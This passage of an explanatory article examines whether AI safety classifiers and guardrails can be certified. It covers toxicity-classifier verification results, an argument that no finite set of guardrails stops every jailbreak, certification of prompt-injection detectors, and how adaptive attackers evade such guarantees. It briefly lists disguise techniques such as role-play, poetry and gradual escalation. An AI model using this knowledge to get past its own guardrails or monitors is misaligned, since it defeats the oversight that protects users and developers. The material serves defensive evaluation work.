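If the lowest possible total gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. If the first is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 4, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. This converts to a score of about 0.12, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would fail this check.

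Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, whether the researchers drew one large box or several smaller ones.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a box that contains even one known miss can never pass. Each classifier missed some of the toxic statements used to draw the boxes, giving them scores of 0.07 or less, far below its threshold. A box can also contain points that don't correspond to any real text, so a failure doesn't always mean that a harmful sentence gets through. A classifier must therefore catch every known example before the test can prove anything about unknown ones, and few useful classifiers will do that.

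Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic statements and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. They used a balanced threshold and a strict one, which was set low enough to catch every toxic statement in a separate test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements.

| Classifier and threshold | Toxic statements caught | Harmless statements flagged | Calculated coverage |
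|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT, strict | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama, both | 100% | 3% | 80% |

When BERT reached perfect coverage, it also flagged most harmless statements. The calculated coverage also differs from the test results. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86% of toxic statements, but its calculated coverage was only 55%. That gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 100. The fitted distribution probably doesn't match real toxic statements well, and an auditor would learn more from the ordinary test.

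The guarantees apply only to the last layer, so they don't rule out a harmful prompt whose representation falls outside the region. They also cover only toxicity, so a classifier for weapons requests would need its own examples.

### What the impossibility argument rules out

Apostol Vassilev argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at NIST, which publicised the argument in June 2026 after a peer-reviewed journal published it.

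The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement "no program shorter than n can produce prompt x" must be true of some harmful prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only a limited number of short programs. If a guardrail could verify the statement for one of these prompts, someone could write a short program that searched through all possible proofs until it found a proof of the statement for x, and then printed x. For a large n, that program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. The guardrail can therefore never verify some truths about harmful prompts.

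The inference from there to successful attacks is weak, because a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. Vassilev's conclusion is still plausible for any guardrail that has to let ordinary requests through, because people can disguise a harmful request in many ways. Vassilev lists poetry, role-play, rare dialects, pictures made of text characters and conversations that escalate gradually.

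If the theorem is right, some prompt will evade the classifier, but the theorem doesn't establish how often such prompts occur. It is consistent with a classifier that misses one attack in a million and with one that misses half. It therefore rules out a certificate of zero misses across all possible prompts, which no sample of attacks could have supported anyway, but it still allows a certificate that a classifier misses at most 5% of attacks from a specified population.

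*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method for choosing the instructions of a language model that screens for prompt injections, so that its miss rate stays below a target. The method found instructions it could certify in all 12 settings tried, and the miss rate on attacks held back for testing never exceeded the target. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limit false alarms instead. They cut the false alarm rate of a phishing detector based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4% to 0.8%, but its miss rate rose from about 6% to 12.5%, an increase that a certificate covering only false alarms would not have shown.

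These guarantees hold only while the attacks resemble the ones in the test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, missed 15% of one collection of policy violations and 46% of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents. Its false alarm rate was about the same on both. The classifier would have met a 20% limit on misses in the first collection but far exceeded it in the second.

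Attackers can make the difference larger on purpose. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) states formally that a stricter test changes the evidence needed for a certificate but can't constrain an attacker who acts after the test ends. So the certifier has to keep observing the system or restrict what can happen to it later.

NIST similarly recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make finding a new bypass take more resources than attackers have, and attack tests like Anthropic's can help measure progress towards that aim.

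Developers can still guarantee zero failures when a control doesn't depend on judging prompts. An email assistant that has no access to a payment system can't send money, whatever instructions an attacker hides in a message. An auditor can check this by reading the assistant's permissions, without estimating how many injections its classifier misses.
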